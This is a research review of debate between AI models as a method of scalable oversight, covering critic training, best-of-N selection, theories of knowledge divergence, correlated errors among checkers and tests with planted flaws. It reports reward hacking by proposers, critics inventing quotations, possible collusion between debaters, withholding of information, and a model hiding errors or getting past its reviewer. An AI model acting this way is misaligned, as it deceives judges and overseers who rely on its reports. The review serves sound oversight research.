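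These tests give only limited reassurance about a model that is already deceptive. Training can easily override an instruction in a prompt, and the researchers left learned deception for later work. They note that debate gives an accurate signal only when both sides try to win. To prevent collusion, they rely on an initial model that isn't misaligned enough to collude with its copy, and on a reward that discourages it from beginning to collude.

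### Knowing the answer and convincing the judge

The critic's reward stopped rising early in training, which could mean that the critic had reached the limit of its ability to find errors. To test this, the researchers used the answer key to train critics on solutions from a fixed proposer. A critic rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do this well, but one rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict improved only slowly.

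The model could therefore recognise many errors but had trouble using them to reach a verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its initial verdict, or its votes too noisy to learn from. The second critic also had a harder task than an ordinary critic because it had to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones. If the judge is what limits performance, a critic that is better at finding flaws would add little until the judge can use them. This might help explain why accuracy under debate levelled off below that of the answer-key run, which the researchers could not otherwise account for.

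### Testing the critic without training it

Reinforcement learning changes both debaters at once, which makes it hard to tell whether the proposer improved because it had a critic or because the critic was getting stronger. Arcadia Alignment separated these effects with nested best-of-N, which selects among outputs and leaves the models unchanged:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions to a problem, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each.
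2. The judge reads every pair and gives the probability that the solution is correct.
3. For each solution, best-of-*m* selection favours the critiques that lower this probability most. The solution's score is its expected probability under that selection.
4. Best-of-*n* selection then favours the solutions with the highest scores.
5. The researchers measure how often the selected solution is correct.

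The values of *m* and *n* set how strongly each side is optimised. If *N* outputs are ranked from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), best-of-*n* selects the output with rank *i* with probability

(*i*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

The best of 50 outputs has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1, 18% when *n* is 10, and 33% when *n* is 20. Researchers can use the formula to vary the selection pressure on each side without generating new outputs.

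A hypothetical example with two solutions shows why optimising the critic might help. Each cell is the judge's probability that one solution is correct after one of three critiques.

| Solution | Critique A | Critique B | Critique C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Flawed | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

Only critique C identifies the flaw. An unoptimised critic gives each solution its average score, so the flawed one narrowly wins. A fully optimised critic always uses its most damaging critique, so the sound solution wins. But if critique C of the sound solution were a persuasive falsehood that scored 0.20, the flawed solution would win under the optimised critic.

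The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker model, as the judge. It covered 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet sometimes solved but got wrong at least 40% of the time. A version with 20 rebuttals to each critique needed about 52,500 model calls per question, at a cost of roughly $500.

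With no critic, selecting programs by the judge's score lowered their accuracy even as their win rate rose, a sign of reward hacking, but on the visual puzzles it raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic generally improved the accuracy of the selected solutions. Optimising that critic with best-of-10 made no further measurable difference in any of the three domains. A check on 30 randomly chosen questions showed the same general pattern.

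Results on individual questions varied widely around the average. On five of the ten programming problems, optimisation helped because it selected critiques that contained a numerical counterexample. On another problem it made things worse. The critic suspected that the program's search could miss the cheapest option, but it tried two inputs and acknowledged that the program handled both correctly. None of its critiques contained a working counterexample, so selection could only favour the ones that sounded best.

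### Does the critic need training?

The two studies' results seem to conflict. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, a critic that was prompted but not trained provided nearly all of the benefit. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training the proposer against a fixed critic (an existing model used through an interface) worked no better than training it with no critic. They concluded that training the proposer and critic together is essential.

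Both conclusions rest on limited evidence. Arcadia Alignment says its results cannot settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. With so few questions, its method could miss a small benefit, and the estimates become noisier as selection concentrates on fewer critiques. Kenton and colleagues give no figures for their fixed critics. These were also different models from the critic they trained, so they may have failed for reasons other than being fixed.

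The amount of optimization pressure probably explains much of the difference. Best-of-10 can make an output at most ten times as likely, and it can select only from the 50 samples already generated. If a misleading tactic appears in one critique in a thousand, a pool of 50 will include it only about 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make a rare tactic common, as it did when impersonation spread to nearly every solution. A proposer under light pressure may never produce anything an ordinary critic can't catch, which would leave a stronger critic with nothing to add.

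Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so neither side can learn a trick on one problem and reuse it on the next. Such tricks seem to transfer well. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the gap between rewards on training problems and on unseen ones widened much more for the answer-key run than for the run with a judge and no critic. They infer that fooling a judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does, perhaps because a judge makes the same mistakes on many questions. A proposer trained against a fixed critic could likewise learn to exploit the critic's blind spots across many problems, and nested best-of-N would not reveal this.

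The difference between the judges is a less convincing explanation. Arcadia Alignment's judge gave a one-word verdict with no reasoning, while Google DeepMind's normal judge reasoned at length. But when Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason on the programming problems and averaged eight verdicts, the results barely changed. The main change was that the proposer did better without a critic. The researchers did not repeat this check on the puzzles or proofs.

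The two studies also differ in the number of critiques per solution. Arcadia Alignment used the average effect of 50 critiques even for its "unoptimised" critic, whereas the DeepMind training used only one critique per solution. A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post reported that averaging over more critiques had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging one had almost none except on programming problems with rebuttals. A single critique from a fixed critic may therefore have given the DeepMind proposer a much noisier signal.

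Related work gives some support both to training the critic alongside the proposer and to keeping it fixed. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) found that a fixed critic's advice became less useful as the model it advised improved, but that critic was meant to help the model, not defeat it. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a fixed model scored solutions during training, and its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones showed no significant decline over 310 steps. The exception was a run in which almost none of the solutions finished any more, which was unlike anything the scorer had been trained on. That scorer wrote no objections and had no judge to persuade, so the result is weak evidence about whether a debater's arguments would stay effective.

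The findings are consistent with each other if a prompted critic is enough at first and training the critic becomes important once the proposer has learned to get past it. An experiment could test this by training one proposer against a critic that is a fixed copy of the starting model and another against a critic that keeps learning, with the same judge, word limit and number of critiques.

### When a rebuttal helps

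Letting the proposer answer the critic has also produced mixed results.

| Study | Judge | Use of debate | Effect of rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Normal | Training on mathematics | No advantage |
| Kenton and colleagues | Weakened | Training on mathematics | Less reward hacking, higher proposer accuracy |
| Arcadia Alignment | One-word verdict | Selecting programs and puzzle answers | Higher proposer accuracy |
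| Arcadia Alignment | One-word verdict | Selecting Lean proofs | Lower proposer accuracy |
| Elasky and colleagues | Reasons first | Labelling programs and puzzle answers | No measurable change |

Elasky and colleagues found that, in the three model pairings where debate helped, the judge's verdict was the same with and without the rebuttals 94 to 99% of the time. They recommend a single critique for labeling an answer because it takes less compute. They don't extend this advice to training, where a rebuttal that doesn't change the verdict might still affect what the debaters learn.

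The weakened judge in the study by Kenton and colleagues could not reason step by step, and the critic's invented quotations easily swayed it when the proposer could not reply. Rebuttals led this judge to pay more attention to the mathematics, and its MCC then declined about as slowly as the normal judge's did without rebuttals, though from a lower starting point. In one debate, the critic told the judge to examine a derivative "carefully" without saying what was wrong. The proposer explained why the step was standard, and the judge accepted the correct answer. But the proposer also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic, so its rebuttals were not good examples of honest argument either. With a third turn, only about a third of the training went into opening solutions, so slower learning may again explain part of the improvement.

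The judge's weakness can't be the whole explanation, because rebuttals had opposite effects under the same judge in Arcadia Alignment's experiment. On the Lean proofs, rebuttals raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, so the proposer was evidently persuading the judge to accept broken proofs. Giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate on the proofs, but debate worked better on the programs and puzzles, so its benefit there came from more than extra text.

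How useful a rebuttal is may also depend on how often the critic attacks sound answers. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with the proposer, and it erred mostly by endorsing flawed answers rather than inventing objections to sound ones, so a rebuttal may have had little to correct. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, and the DeepMind critic rarely conceded by the end of training, so many sound answers in those experiments needed a defence. The normal DeepMind judge could often dismiss a false objection by itself, while the weakened one needed the proposer's help. If this explanation is right, a rebuttal helps most when false objections are common, the judge can't reject them unaided, and the judge can check the proposer's reply. None of the three studies separately varied how often the critic attacked sound answers, so the explanation remains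 untested.

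## Critics with different knowledge, and how many to use

In most debate experiments, the proposer and the critic are copies of the same model. This makes it easy to match their strength, but they also share the same gaps in knowledge. If the model never learned that two drugs interact, neither copy will point out the danger. A critic from another developer might, even if it is weaker overall.

*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) analyzes mathematically how much a difference in knowledge adds to the value of debate. The paper contains theorems but no experiments.

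### What a critic's knowledge adds

Young's theory represents knowledge geometrically:

1. Every possible output is a point in a space with many dimensions.
2. A model can produce only the outputs in one part of that space, its *subspace*, which depends on what it has learned.
3. One direction in the space stands for quality. The further an output points that way, the higher it scores, up to a maximum of 1.
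4. The best score a model can reach alone depends on how much of the quality direction lies inside its subspace. Call the stronger model's best score *K*.
5. Debate lets the models use both subspaces. Call the part of the quality direction that only the other model can reach η (eta).

The new directions are at right angles to the old ones, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the best score in a debate as √(*K*² + η²). Debate therefore adds

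√(*K*² + η²) − *K*.

If *K* is 0.8 and η is 0.1, debate adds about 0.006. If η is 0.6, it adds 0.2, so six times as much private knowledge produces about 32 times the gain. When η is small, the gain is roughly η²/(2*K*), and when η is much larger than *K*, the gain is close to η. Young calls the change between these two cases a phase transition, but the formula rises smoothly.

The formula does not include the critic's overall ability. A critic that would score only 0.6 alone still adds 0.2 if none of its knowledge overlaps with the proposer's, while one that scores 0.8 adds nothing if its knowledge is the same as the proposer's. Young concludes that self-play, which Irving and colleagues chose because it matches the debaters' strength, removes debate's advantage, because η is zero when the models are identical. Training a single model on a judge's feedback should then do just as well.

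The theory also implies a limit on the number of useful rounds. If each round reveals one thing the other side didn't know, further rounds add nothing once the critic has revealed everything relevant. Young expects short debates to be enough for variants of one base model, and longer debates to help when the models were trained on different data.

### When another debater stops being worth its cost

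The same formula covers a third debater, or a tenth. Let *a* be the score that the existing debaters can reach together. A newcomer with private knowledge η adds

√(*a*² + η²) − *a* = η² / (√(*a*² + η²) + *a*).

*a* appears only in the denominator of the right-hand side, so the same η contributes less as *a* grows. In an invented example, the first model can reach 0.5 alone and each added model has an η of 0.3.

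| Debaters | Best score | Added by the last debater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.073 |
| 4 | 0.721 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 0.781 | 0.060 |

Suppose we subtract *c* from the score for each extra debater. For small η, the next debater adds about η²/(2*a*), so Young's rule is to stop adding debaters once *a* reaches η²/(2*c*). With *c* = 0.07, this threshold is about 0.64, and the developer should stop at three debaters.

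Young states that returns diminish whenever the developer adds the most informative model first, but the proof works only if each added model brings no more private knowledge than the one before. Returns can increase when pieces of knowledge are useful only in combination. Suppose one critic has a reading from a badly calibrated instrument and another knows only the size of the calibration error. On its own, the reading helps little and the correction not at all. In Young's geometry, with *K* = 0.8, the first critic might add 0.002 and the second 0.198. A developer who followed the stopping rule would stop after the first critic.

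### Rewards that discourage sharing

When an answer depends on combining what two debaters know, a debater trying to win may also withhold its half. Young shows this with a game in which two debaters take turns. Each can share what it knows, or withhold it and argue for its own position. Both receive the score of the final answer, and a debater that withholds also receives a bonus, λ (lambda).

Suppose the answer scores 1 if both debaters share, 0.8 if both hold back, and 0.5 if only one shares. The first debater can work out in advance that if it holds back, the second does best to hold back too, since sharing alone would score only 0.5.

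| Bonus λ | First debater's reward for sharing | First debater's reward for holding back | Score of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The threshold λ* is the score when both debaters share minus the score when both hold back, which is 0.2 here. With a bonus of 0.3, the second debater would still share if the first did, but the first has no reason to share. Both debaters earn more than they would by sharing, and the answer is worse.

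Young describes λ as the competitive incentive in debate, but in the game it is a payment for withholding information, whether or not the debater wins. In front of a judge, a debater that withholds a decisive fact may well lose. Young relies on this pressure elsewhere in the paper to argue that debate forces a model to reveal what only it knows. A zero-sum reward also gives neither debater a share in the quality of the answer, so λ* can't be determined from an ordinary debate. The game proves that competition can stop debaters from combining knowledge, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens. It is still a reason to consider more cooperative rules when neither model could find the answer alone.

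### Why an identical critic can still help

Copies helped in the training study by Kenton and colleagues and on three of the five pairings tested by Elasky and colleagues, contrary to the prediction that a copy adds nothing. Even when the same Qwen model was proposer, critic and judge, so that no role had knowledge the others lacked, showing the judge the critic's opening statement as well as the answer raised its macro-F1 by 4.6 points with the original prompt and 5.7 with the simpler one.

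Young's assumptions explain the mismatch. Young defines *K* as the best output a model could produce, and assumes that training a single model finds it. Real models often produce worse outputs than they could, so a second look can help. Young also assumes a judge who is never fooled, which rules out reward hacking, the main thing the critic prevented in the study by Kenton and colleagues. Young acknowledges both idealisations, along with the assumption that quality is a single direction, which can't represent a rule such as "an output is either harmful or it isn't". The formula is meant as a ceiling on what debate can add. But if that ceiling is zero for identical models and the measured gain is positive, the theory leaves out part of what a critic does.

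A critic may help because its role is different. In the double-consultancy test by Elasky and colleagues, a second copy defended its own answer instead of criticizing the first. This raised macro-F1 by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points on the larger Qwen pairing, where a critic added at least 7, and lowered it by 5.6 points on the smaller one. The comparison is imperfect because the judge gave a separate verdict on each consultant's answer. Still, the instruction to examine someone else's answer appears to help more than the extra copy does.

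There is also evidence from work without a judge that a second look itself improves answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate between copies of a model with having each copy revise its own answer in isolation. On a set of hard arithmetic word problems, a Qwen model was right 25.6% of the time on a single attempt. Isolated revision reached 61.0%. Debate reached 58.8% and used more than three times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as isolated revision.

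A zero-sum reward can also matter, because it gives the critic an incentive to search for mistakes that the same model, as proposer, has no incentive to expose. None of these experiments separates the effect of the reward from the effects of the critic's role and of a second look at the answer.

A copy tends to miss the errors it would make itself. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each was more likely to accept an error it had also made, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports the same bias toward a model's own wrong solutions and those of its close relatives. Checkers from other families were more useful the less their answers resembled the solver's. An identical critic is therefore more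 useful than Young's theory allows, but a different one may be more useful than an identical one.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using another model helps only if it fails on different questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. In its simplest form, their measure is

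(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that are each right on 90% of two-choice questions would agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 91%, the measure is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Across 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. All nine models used as judges also tended to favour models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions).

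These results concern models that answer or grade separately. Goel and colleagues did not test debate, which they list as a subject for later work, and their evidence is correlational. Still, the results suggest that improving both sides in a debate may make the critic more able but less independent.

Choosing critics from different companies is a poor guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

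Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that puts a checker's accuracy and its independence on one scale. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that two checkers accept, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their mistakes. The share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

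The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from making the same mistakes. Throughout the next table, the first checker accepts 20% of false claims. The error rates are invented, but 0.36 and 0.26 are average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across model families.

| Second checker | False claims it accepts | ρ | False claims both accept |
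|---|---|---|---|
| Makes exactly the same mistakes | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |
| Different family, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |

Taking the second checker from a different model family helps about as much as cutting its error rate from 20% to 15%. Most of the benefit disappears if that checker is somewhat less accurate. This corrects Young's theory, in which only the difference in knowledge matters.

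The measured benefit was even smaller. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models assess fixed true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of the false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

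Part of that test needs no answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent. When the researchers applied the check to the models' written verdicts, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, it caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset.

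### More critics, more objections

Adding critics raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose 30% of answers are flawed, each critic objects to 60% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones, and the critics err independently.

| Critics | Flawed answers with an objection | Sound answers with an objection | Chance of a flaw after any objection | Chance of a flaw if all are silent |
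|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |
| 3 | 94% | 27% | 60% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 99% | 41% | 51% | 0.7% |

With more critics, a lack of objections is much stronger evidence that an answer is sound, but each objection is weaker evidence of a flaw, and the judge has more objections to check. With five critics, about half of the answers that draw an objection are sound.

This reassurance depends heavily on the critics being independent. Suppose instead that a fifth of flaws are invisible to every critic, and that each critic catches 75% of the rest, which is still 60% of all flaws. If five critics report no flaw, the chance that one exists is then 12.7% instead of 0.7%, and even fifty critics would miss the invisible fifth.

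That shared blind spot is hard to infer from comparing critics two at a time. Take four flaws and three critics, A, B and C:

| | Flaw 1 | Flaw 2 | Flaw 3 | Flaw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team: missed by | A, B and C | A only | B only | C only |
| Second team: missed by | nobody | A and B | A and C | B and C |

In both teams, each critic misses two flaws and each pair of critics misses one flaw in common, so the pairwise correlations are all zero. Yet the first team as a whole misses a flaw, while the second catches them all.

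Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general version of this point and finds that it matters in practice. When 67 models from 21 providers attempted the same competition mathematics problems, all of them failed on 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. The observed figure rests on only 17 problems and measures problem solving, not criticism. Chen concludes that gains come from models that fail on different questions, not from a larger number of models. Panels of judges have a similar limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

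Studies of AI reviewers offer some practical support for using different critics rather than repeating the same one. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), AI reviewers running on different models flagged partly different paragraphs of scientific papers, and human reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs from the AI ones. But different objections aren't necessarily right. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), LLMs reviewing code for computer chips rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. The paper recommends that engineers measure false rejections, and that they combine different models, or settle the models' disagreements by simulation, before asking one model repeatedly.

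### What else the same budget could buy

A debate uses more computing power than a single answer, so a fair test has to compare it with another method that uses as much. In most such tests, models revise each other's answers and then vote, with no judge to persuade.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) is the largest study, covering 23 open-weight models. Three copies of a model answered a question, then read one another's answers and revised their own over two further rounds, producing nine answers. In the matched comparison, the model answered nine times independently, and the most common answer counted as its final answer.

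| Task | One answer | Three copies, three rounds | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School word problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Everyday reasoning | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate appears to improve on a single answer, but not on voting. The difference between debate and voting is significant only on the last task, where voting does better. The comparison also favoured debate, which used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because every model had to reread the others' answers.

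Ferreira and colleagues had 80 teams of three different models debate, and on average the teams scored 1.04 points lower than a vote over nine independent answers from the same models. The mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical copies, but voting benefited at least as much from the same variety without any discussion. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange of answers.

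Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. In an early version of this one, debate trailed by 1.84 points, mostly because long transcripts had filled some models' context windows and left them unable to answer. After the researchers enlarged those windows, the gap was 0.06 points.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the pattern. If each of *n* models has a fixed number of tokens and must read *m* tokens from every other model, it has (*n* − 1)*m* fewer left for its own reasoning. Independent answers followed by a vote therefore do at least as well as debate, unless reading the others lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve alone, however long it reasoned. That exception is close to what Young's η describes. The small open-weight models in the experiment may have had too little private knowledge to benefit, or may have failed to share it. In *What Does Multi-Agent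 Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), models debated opinion questions, and in more than 90% of comparisons a model ended with the option it had started with.

These results are weak evidence against debate before a judge, because the critic there doesn't have to change the proposer's mind. Voting also requires short answers that a program can compare, and a research plan isn't one. It also discards correct answers that only a minority gives. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models took a multiple-choice test. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model (90.5%). Some of the correct minority answers were probably lucky guesses. In the other cases, a knowledgeable critic could help, provided that the judge can recognise a good argument when only one debater makes it.

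When debate takes place before a judge, a developer has to decide whether computing power would help more as a critic or as a better judge. Most of debate's advantage disappeared when Elasky and colleagues made the larger Qwen model the judge, so a developer who trusts a model enough to let it judge may have little need for a copy of it as critic. If the developer doesn't trust the model, the relevant comparison is between a copy of it and an equally accurate critic from another model family, with the same proposer, judge and reward. None of the debate experiments described here makes that comparison.

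## Measuring and adjusting a critic's strength

Before choosing a critic or changing how hard it attacks, a developer needs to know the critic's detection and false-alarm rates. Measuring these rates requires answers whose flaws are already known, and such answers are scarce on the tasks where debate would be most useful. One way to create them is to plant flaws in sound answers.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews code. To train and test it, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and to explain each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The explanations recorded what a good critique should mention. The researchers also asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Contractors didn't always do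 this, but the requirement made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

### A test with planted flaws

The procedure below combines this method with the critic-judge audit that Elasky and colleagues propose.

1. Collect answers that the current proposer wrote to real tasks and that experts have checked and found sound.
2. Plant one flaw in half of them, and write down where it is and why it matters. Discard any flaw that an older critic finds on every attempt.
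3. Shuffle the flawed and sound answers together. Run the critic on all of them, with the same prompt, word limit and computing budget it will have in use, and count its objections to each kind.
4. Check whether each objection to a flawed answer names the planted flaw. Ask an expert to read the objections to the sound answers.
5. Have the judge classify the same answers without a critic, and compare its two rates with the critic's.
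6. Show the judge the critic's correct objections mixed with false ones that sound equally serious, and compare how often it upholds each kind.
7. Adjust the critic if necessary. Repeat the test with new answers whenever the proposer has clearly improved.

A critic's detection rate and false-alarm rate don't depend on how many of the test answers are flawed, but the share of its objections that are correct does. Take a critic with a detection rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If half of the answers are flawed, 91% of its objections are correct, but if one answer in twenty is flawed, only 34% of them are. If flaws are that rare in use, a developer who plants them in half of the test answers and reports the 91% will make the critic look much more reliable than it is.

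The test also has to be fairly large. If a critic catches 80 of 100 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 72–88%. If it catches 320 of 400, the interval narrows to about 76–84%.

Step 4 is needed because a critic can object to a flawed answer for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains test sets of sound and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, most of them with expert notes on each error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the error. The best model named the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. When o3 could also see a correct solution, it named the first error in 79%, so models can recognise some errors that they otherwise miss.

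The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program but misidentified what was wrong with it. The best model explained the mistake in 40% of these arguments, and human experts did so in 26%. The experts often disagreed with each other, so some cases may be ambiguous. Even so, a judge will probably find it hard to notice when a critic reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason.

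An objection to a supposedly sound answer can be correct, because the experts may have missed something. Counting every such objection as a false alarm would therefore penalise a critic for some correct objections. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one reviewer had rated flawless. Where it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

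Step 6 tests whether the judge verifies objections or simply accepts them. If it upholds 80% of the correct objections and 75% of the false ones, it is mostly accepting objections without checking them, and the critic's false alarms will lead it to make errors.

### What planted flaws miss

Inserted flaws differ from the errors that models make on their own. In the CriticGPT study, inserted bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to spot, than the natural bugs that reviewers had caught in ChatGPT output. After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. A test should therefore include some natural errors, although these are also a biased sample because they include only errors that somebody has caught.

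A critic's detection rate also depends on who wrote the answer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, tested a later OpenAI code reviewer on known bugs. The reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's programming model. When the researchers cut the reviewer's reasoning budget, its detection rate also fell faster on the Codex code. The reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model, as the two sides often are in debate. A critic's detection rate on human-written answers may therefore overstate how well it will do against a proposer.

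Planted flaws are an even worse guide to errors that a capable proposer hides. A contractor planting a bug usually makes a small change to a working program. A proposer trying to get a wrong answer accepted could build the whole answer around the flaw and spread it over many steps that each look reasonable. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines, and Recchia and colleagues warn that the errors they studied may differ from those of deceptive models or of models trained in debate.

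McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to write more realistic flaws, and Recchia and colleagues describe earlier work that trained a "sneaky" model to write wrong but convincing solutions. A developer could reward a copy of the proposer for each flaw that both the critic and the judge miss, so that the test becomes harder as the proposer improves. But a model that was already hiding errors on purpose would have a reason to plant flaws that are easy to find, which would make the critic look stronger than it is.

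OpenAI also watches for signs that the code generator is learning to get past its reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues say that nobody can measure this directly, so they track how often programmers change their code after the reviewer comments on it. Programmers make changes after 46% of its comments on Codex-written code and 53% of its comments on human-written code. This data is easy to collect and doesn't require labels for the correct answers, but it doesn't cover bugs that the reviewer never mentions.

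### Finding more flaws and inventing more

A critic can find more flaws by making more claims, but more of those claims will then be false or trivial. McAleese and colleagues found throughout their project that the models that invented bugs most often were also more likely to catch the real ones.

OpenAI trained CriticGPT by RLHF, using contractors' ratings of critiques and a reward model that learned to predict those ratings. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with natural errors. CriticGPT also caught more deliberately inserted bugs than contractors, who typically spent about fifty minutes on each program.

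To control the trade-off after training, the researchers added a search method called Force Sampling Beam Search:

1. Make the critic begin a comment by quoting a passage of the program, and sample four versions of what follows.
2. Keep the two versions that the reward model scores highest.
3. Make the critic add another comment to each, again sampling four versions, and repeat until there have been four rounds and 28 critiques.
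4. Choose the critique with the highest value of *R* + λ*k*, where *R* is the reward model's score, *k* is the number of comments, and λ is a bonus for each comment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critique with two comments scores 1.0, one with five comments scores 0.4, and each comment adds λ to the score. When λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique is chosen. Raising λ to 0.3 changes the totals to 1.6 and 1.9, and the longer critique is chosen instead. A developer can therefore make the critic more or less aggressive by changing λ, without retraining the critic.

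The search produced a curve along which more comprehensive critiques also contained more spurious claims. People working with CriticGPT achieved a better tradeoff than the curve, because they deleted many of its invented bugs and kept most of the real ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which point on the curve would be best for training, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each setting, which was too expensive.

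Tools can improve a critic's detection rate and false-alarm rate at once. In the 2025 work by Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run the program. Before making a critic more aggressive, a developer should check whether it lacks the tools to test possible flaws.

### How aggressive a critic should be

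The right setting depends on the cost of each kind of error. As an illustration, suppose that 30% of answers are flawed and that the judge always follows the critic. Rejecting a sound answer costs 1. A cautious critic has a detection rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and an aggressive one has rates of 0.9 and 0.4. If accepting a flawed answer costs *c*, the average cost per answer is

*c* · 0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.7*f*,

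where *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

| Policy | Cost if accepting a flaw costs 1 | Cost if accepting a flaw costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious critic | 0.185 | 0.785 |
| Aggressive critic | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Accept every answer | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| Reject every answer | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When accepting a flawed answer is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the cautious critic is better, and the aggressive critic is slightly worse than having no critic and accepting everything. When accepting a flawed answer is five times as bad, the aggressive critic is much better, and the cautious critic is worse than rejecting everything. The two critics do equally well when accepting a flawed answer is about twice as bad as rejecting a sound one.

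That break-even point moves as the proposer improves. If only 5% of answers are flawed, accepting a flawed answer has to be nearly 17 times as harmful as a false rejection before the aggressive critic is worth using. A setting that suited the start of training may therefore be too harsh by the end, unless the remaining flaws are also more dangerous.

A judge that checks objections reduces the loss from using an aggressive critic. If both types of error have a loss of 1, and the judge upholds every correct objection but dismisses three quarters of the false ones, the aggressive critic's loss falls from 0.31 to 0.10, while the cautious critic's falls only to 0.16. A judge that is better at rejecting false objections can tolerate more of them.

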